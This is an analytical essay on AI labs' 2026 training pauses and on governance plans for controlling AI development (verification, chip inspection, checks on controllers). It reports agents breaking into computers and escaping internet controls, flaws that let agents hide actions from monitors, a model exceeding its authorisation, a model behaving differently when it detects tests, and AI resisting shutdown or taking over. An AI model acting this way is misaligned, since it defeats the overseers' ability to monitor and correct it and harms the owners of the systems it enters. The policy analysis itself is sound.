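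OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. On 22 October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

On 28 September, news broke that the company was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers got a better model two and a half to seven weeks later than they would have got the shelved one.

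### Calls for a slower pace

People inside the companies also called for restraint. Employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises his three proposals: companies should give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments should work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

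OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators have begun work, but thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access promised, partly because of trade secrets.

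Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation, during which Amodei published his September essay. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, not to faster growth in computing power. Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, so its summer pause had not stopped it from building new models.

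Outsiders could easily have missed this acceleration. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. METR's evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it could have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the same secrecy would make it hard to confirm that a company had slowed down.

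On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later, after the largest initial public offering on record.

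### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay.

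Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, along with the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The company had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, although it had put out updated versions of its top models that same month.

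Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, listing it as a risk to investors. The author still believes something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, but the prospectus doesn't show how much work Anthropic gave up.

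Six weeks is a short time at the speed METR measured. Suppose that progress runs at 1.9 times its former rate and that a delay stops it completely. In a year with six lost weeks, the company would still advance as far as it once did in about 87 weeks:

(52 − 6) × 1.9 ≈ 87

To return to its old pace, AI development would have to stop for nearly 25 weeks a year, or about 17 at the low end of METR's range. Delaying one model's pretraining also leaves researchers free to improve existing models, so the delay probably slows progress by less than its full length.

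Six weeks is a large part of the gap between competitors. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose almost half its lead if it stopped for six weeks and its rival did not. The delay could therefore be a significant sacrifice for Anthropic while giving everyone else very little extra time.

### What the competitors did

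In August the two companies paused at about the same time, so neither had a clear chance to overtake the other. They hadn't negotiated the pauses. Each had discovered that its agents were breaking into other people's computers and needed to find out why.

Competition was much more visible in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days, and a new model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI cut the standard price of its Astra line by 20%. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it also claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they show that it thought it had lost little ground by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

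Altman reportedly told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*). Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have hurt it yet. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy them that day. Any harm would come later, because a model due to begin pretraining in November wouldn't have been on sale by December anyway.

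### What the government did

Trump's government gave companies little reason to think it would slow them down. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed on what he called a "morally binding" accord. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, but none of these promises limits how fast they can develop AI. No law enforces the accord, and Duball describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

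The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

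The Super Intelligence Force started work in mid-October by telling developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It had good reason to, because companies had often disclosed break-ins weeks or months late. In November it discussed national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Justice Department set up its own task force, whose duties include advising on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

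On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the accord's first dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and will aim to have its committee review compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could eventually make companies' claims about their own restraint easier to verify, but each company hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development for auditors to check. The next day, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that Trump still maintained that nobody could put the brakes on AI development.

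### Arguments or accidents

The timing suggests that accidents changed companies' behaviour more than arguments did. Three years of warnings led to letters, summits and a pledge that Anthropic withdrew. Two leading developers paused training within about six weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face. Public opposition to AI was also growing, but it focused mostly on data centres and can't easily explain why OpenAI stopped training days after an agent got past its internet controls.

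Arguments probably still affected how companies responded. OpenAI could call on METR and Redwood because people who worried about AI had spent years building organisations to test it. Objections from OpenAI's researchers helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest sign that staff pressure can work. Developers have also begun to share data that they used to keep secret. In November OpenAI published a measure of how its models had improved in pretraining. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's figures in response, as a step towards possible common limits.

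Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that an argument alone can slow a company, if Amodei is right that no incident caused the delay. But he announced it after four months of incidents, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect its models from theft. Better security could also make a longer pause possible later. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that a company that stopped after building a dangerous model might have it stolen and end up racing the thief. thezvi reports that Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers didn't slow down. Christiano wanted them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment had caught up, but none has announced such a pause.

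Companies also tend to respond to accidents by fixing what went wrong. After each escape, OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and started training again. This is a sensible response to agents that break into computers, but it would do little about AI gradually taking over leaders' work, which may never cause an incident that a company has to respond to.

### What would count as restraint that held

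A short pause can be worthwhile if it gives engineers time to fix a dangerous fault. To show that a company can resist competitive pressure, however, a limit must require a sacrifice, the company must keep it while a rival gains, and outsiders must be able to check it.

The strongest case of a slowdown may be Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which predated the summer's incidents. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches.

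| Restraint in 2026 | How long it lasted | Cost to the company | What rivals did | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Much of its lead, by its own account | Narrowed the gap, by the same account | That the model wasn't on general sale |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Little that is visible | Anthropic paused too | Very little |
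| Anthropic's summer training pause | Several weeks | Little that is visible | OpenAI paused too | Very little |
| OpenAI's September training pause | At most 11 days | Little that is visible | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 | Evaluators had not verified later security fixes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days until its successor | Some lost sales | Anthropic and Google released new flagships | That the model never went on sale |
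| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, unfinished in early December | Possibly part of its lead | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra | A statement in the prospectus, but not the schedule |

Outsiders could check a release much more easily than a training run. But a developer that holds back a model can still use it internally to build the next one. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic does this with its unreleased models.

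Anthropic's delay could become a better test in January 2027. It would meet all three conditions if Anthropic kept waiting with its security work unfinished, even though OpenAI or Google had moved clearly ahead by then, and if its outside evaluators could say publicly when pretraining began and whether the company had met its own standard first.

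## What it would take to control AI deployment

Anthropic set the length of its own delay and can end it at any time. A society would have to meet five requirements to decide what AI may do without relying on a company's good intentions. It would need to see what developers are building and automating, have a legitimate body that can make decisions, be able to stop a system people rely on, keep rivals from gaining by breaking the rules, and do all this without giving unchecked power to whoever runs the controls.

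### Seeing what companies build and automate

Governments most need to know how much AI research AI systems are doing themselves. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automating this work could compress years of progress into months. According to the Greek site InfoCom, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, writing in a personal capacity, say that people who withdraw from the research may lose the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has urged the US government to prepare for this automation. It wants reports on how much of the research process companies have automated, according to thezvi.

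A government couldn't learn much from a single percentage for the share of research that is automated. Suppose one developer automates 80% of its research hours but people still choose every question, while another automates 40% and lets AI choose the questions. The second has given up more control, even though it reports the lower figure. Companies also measure this themselves. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research, but a stricter definition of leading would give a lower number. Reports would also have to be frequent, because Anthropic's figure rose to that level in only six months.

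Embedded evaluators, the outsiders with near-employee access that Amodei proposed, could check what companies report. They matter more now that ordinary tests are becoming less informative. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that about half the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Apollo's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee in September that tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). Embedded evaluators could also examine training records and the model's everyday work.

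But embedded evaluators work with the company's permission. Paul Christiano complained in November that three METR researchers had spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and couldn't publish the results, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). METR did publish its overall conclusions, but without much of the supporting evidence. Evaluators also can't stop a release. According to Rodriguez, Astra's testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A law could let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's approval and show the confidential evidence to a regulator, but the regulator would still need the power to act on it.

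### A body with the right to decide

Legislatures have a better claim than companies to decide how much authority AI should have, but they are slow. One remedy is to agree on responses before an emergency. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd proposes "red lines", dangerous behaviour that would trigger a planned response such as turning off the model or slowing development more broadly. He thinks that without them, people get used to abilities that would have alarmed them a couple of years earlier. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests thresholds for automated AI research. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they mostly propose ways to prepare.

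A legislature could spend a year debating such a threshold, and an agency might then have to apply it within a day. In the United States, Congress would first have to pass the law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks large majorities might already support protecting models from theft and tightening controls on chip exports, and possibly protecting whistleblowers, but none of these measures would determine whether Tarn Freight may let software dismiss a driver.

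An international body would face more resistance. InfoCom reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would completely reject any globalist scheme to control AI. Even a willing president would have to settle who gets a vote. An agreement among the countries that make AI and its chips could bind billions of people elsewhere who had no say in it.

### Stopping a system people rely on

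Stopping a company from building a more powerful model is easier than switching off one that people already use. Rodriguez points out that developers could stop all work on stronger models tomorrow and their customers could go on using today's. A system in use can also be switched off. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off its two most advanced models after a government order. But its customers could turn to other models, and few had yet built a whole organisation around the ones they lost.

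A society can keep the option of switching off an AI system by maintaining the people, equipment and procedures to do the work without it. In May 2021 Ireland's health service shut down all its computer systems after a ransomware attack. Hospitals cancelled many appointments, but they could keep treating patients because doctors and nurses still knew how to work with pen and paper. Full recovery took about four months. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks to have exit plans for outside computer services that support their critical functions. Governments could require similar plans for AI systems that run hospitals, power grids or large employers.

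Tarn could practise planning its routes by hand one day a month. If it made 20% fewer deliveries on those days, and worked 21 days a month, it would lose about 1% of its yearly deliveries. That is a modest loss in return for being able to say no to a supplier, but a rival that skipped the practice would avoid it. A rule requiring every haulier to practise would remove this disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

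A second supplier may be less useful than it looks, because both suppliers may be selling the same underlying model. Fallback capacity protects people only against their own dependence. It would not stop AI systems that had copied themselves elsewhere and were resisting shutdown, a possibility Christiano discusses in his second Hinton Lecture.

### Keeping rivals from gaining by defection

The most detailed answer to international competition is a scenario called Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters published in July 2026. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, and both can verify what the other's are doing. Neither government has to trust the other, because both would know where nearly all the advanced AI chips were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan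 A* (2026) describes how they would find out, and other researchers have suggested ways to check what the chips are doing. An inspector's work might go like this:

1. At the factory, the inspector counts new chips and confirms that they go only to licensed buyers. This is feasible because very few companies design advanced AI chips and very few plants can make them.
2. To find older chips, the inspector follows sales records and looks for buildings that use as much electricity as a small city. The plan's authors expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips in this way.
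3. Both countries move these chips to licensed data centres, where the inspector checks them against a register and looks for any that are missing.
4. Monitoring equipment shows roughly what the chips are doing. For example, training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that suitable equipment would take one to two years to develop.
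5. The inspector picks pieces of recorded work at random, repeats them and checks that the results match. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But a matching result shows only that the chips ran the program the company declared, not that it was safe. And no inspection of chips can show whether Ruth Amsel still makes Tarn's decisions. Weapons are also difficult to inspect, because few armies would let a rival open up their drones. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile devices that use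 AI in sensitive fields.

Hidden chips might also be enough for a secret project. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open problems published the day after the scenario, the team estimates that a tenth of the computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for other amounts, a project with *r* times less computing power takes

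*r*^0.78

times as long. Suppose that a developer with a quarter of the world's chips could go through an intelligence explosion in a year. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would have about a 17th as many and would need about nine years, or between five and 13 using the team's range. This fits reasonably well with the authors' own estimate of more than a decade. It would be too optimistic if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with far fewer chips, and the scenario therefore also restricts research on more efficient methods.

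Getting the American and Chinese governments to sign a deal may be harder than catching them if they cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept a large American lead as containment. In a post about 2028, Anthropic favours protecting that lead with strict controls on chip exports. If the American government expected those controls to work, it would have less reason to sign a deal, although Wiblin thinks they would give it more leverage in negotiations.

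Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. This approach avoids waiting for a treaty, but it works only while China stays behind. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both.

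Any agreement might also collapse. With a 7% chance of failing each year, it would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting ten years. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A calls for computers built after the deal to carry kill switches that the rival country controls, so that neither side could use them to race ahead. Tom Davidson, who led the report on AI-enabled coups, calls those extra computers "dry tinder" because they could speed up an intelligence explosion if the rules broke down. Limiting the number of chips would reduce that risk and might be easier to enforce, but it would also mean giving up more of AI's benefits.

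### Who checks the controllers

Anyone able to inspect every data centre and switch off any model would be one of the most powerful people in the world. A critic in The Harvard Salient raises this objection to remedies Dean Ball discussed at Harvard, such as limiting information about AI to a trusted few. Ball preferred agreements and incentives to direct bans, which he feared would drive dangerous development underground. The critic replies that taxpayers would be paying a handful of companies, presumably including Ball's employer, to run a monopoly.

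The critic may be treating an emergency measure as Ball's main plan, since Ball has otherwise argued for several competing centres of power. But the objection applies to many other proposals. People are most willing to give a government new powers during an emergency, and the few who already had access to the best AI would be well placed to decide when the emergency was over.

Giving everyone access creates the opposite danger. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* calls the two outcomes domination and chaos. Suppose an AI system could help its user cause a catastrophe, and one person in a million would use it that way. The chance that at least one user would try is about 0.01% if 100 people have access, and about 63% if a million do. A government could instead vary access by ability, restricting help with designing viruses while leaving writing, coding and legal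 advice open to everyone. But some abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are useful for both attack and defence.

Plan A relies on openness to limit abuses of power. Developers would publish how they train their models and what values they put into them, but customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in several countries would then catch up with the leader. Critics reply that published research also helps secret projects. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader proposed security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Kokotajlo answered that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, each could do so in secret.

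Chip tracking raises the same concern about control. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison with a global panopticon. This is reasonable while the rules cover only specialised chips in huge buildings, since nobody would have to inspect home computers. It becomes less reassuring as training methods improve, because inspectors would have to visit universities too if their computers could train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that stopping this trend completely could require measures that look authoritarian.

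Centralising development inside a government would make the problem worse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing detailed responses to theft, military threats and an internal power grab. But a plotter who ran the project would know those plans and might command the people meant to carry them out. Fist and colleagues sensibly try to avoid proposing regulatory machinery that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

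Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties, and there is some evidence that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators. However, a chief executive building a real secret loyalty would try much harder to hide it, and could keep auditors away from the data that revealed it. Requiring several people to approve every change to a model's training would make such concealment harder.

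Even a model with no hidden loyalties could help a ruler break the law if openly ordered to. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse seriously unlawful orders, and that governments use only such agents in powerful positions. If Amsel told her agents to hide brake failures from the safety inspector, they would refuse, as some of her former employees might have. This would restore part of the protection that the public loses when rulers replace their staff with software.

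The proposal depends on the quality of the law and of whoever interprets it. A president with a loyal legislature could legalise what he wanted to do, and in a constitutional crisis the agents would need some way to determine which court to follow. The law also permits some abuses. If it let an agency buy and analyse citizens' personal data, a law-following system could do so on a scale no human staff could match. A contract can set stricter limits. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball explains that Anthropic's contract with the US defence department barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the department designated Claude a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using it, though the extent of the ban was unclear when Ball spoke.

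Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could check a government more effectively if they had AI as capable as its own. There are precedents for this. The US Congress set up its own budget office in 1974 so it would not have to rely on the president's figures, and Britain has given opposition parties public money for their parliamentary work since 1975. A similar fund could pay for computing power and technical staff. But Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money, so such support would need protection from whichever party holds the majority. The institutions would also need different suppliers. If the president, the courts and the opposition all used one company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect all of them.

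Broader ownership would spread the income from AI. Plan A projects that only 8% of Americans will have paid jobs by 2036–37, so it includes a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to everyone. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. People who live on a dividend need some way to defend it. Voting shares would give them more power than a payment would, unless founders kept most of the votes, as they have at Meta and Alphabet.

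The computer scientist Stephen Casper would stop research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira says Casper worries more about a few companies having extremely powerful AI than about AI escaping control. His position makes more sense with a pause in AI development, which he also supports. If companies kept building stronger systems without alignment research, those systems might end up beyond anyone's control, including the public's.

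### Comparing whole plans

Christiano thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, while they build the security and governance needed to stop later. His third lecture covers transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Slowing down before anyone has built a dangerous model would also leave less to steal, and theft was his worry about stopping later. He told his audience that developing AI as fast as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover, though he has no model behind the number. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae, so his estimates depend heavily on the pace he assumes.

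Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three possible outcomes for AI, according to The News International, citing The Information. In the one he favours, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety rules and audits models before release. In another, the leading developers pool their research in a consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply its models to member countries. In the third, one company's AI learns to improve itself, giving the company enough economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips AI runs on. Altman called this outcome terrible and named it after Eliezer Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence.

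The table adds the policy of holding on to an American lead, which governments have already tried on a large scale.

| Plan | How it would control AI | Where it is weakest | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Verified US–China limits and open research | Getting both governments to agree, and stopping AI once the economy runs on it | Export licences for chips, but no joint inspections |
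| Christiano's slowdown | Slow down first, then build security and governance | Rivals that don't join | Short pauses by single companies |
| Inspection agency | Common rules and audits before release | Forcing a powerful state to comply | Nuclear inspections since 1957, but no equivalent for AI |
| Joint research body | One consortium supplies the best models | Checking whoever runs the consortium | CERN, which has no comparable commercial or military power |
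| One dominant company | The winner disables its rivals | Nobody can check the winner | Nothing |
| American lead | Export controls hold China back | China has every reason to race | Chip controls since 2022, which Chinese developers have partly evaded |

Plan A is the only one of these that describes a detailed mechanism for all five requirements. It estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Plan A also leaves open how to design a regulator that the industry couldn't capture, since it expects companies to have tens of trillions of dollars at stake.

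The deal's mechanism for stopping may be weaker than it looks. If the world's stock of AI computers doubled every year for six years after the deal, about 98% of them would have been built since it was made. The threat of losing those computers might keep both countries to the deal. But if one country broke it, its rival could enforce it only by destroying most of the computers that produced that country's food, goods and citizens' dividend, when few people still had a job or remembered how to do the work.
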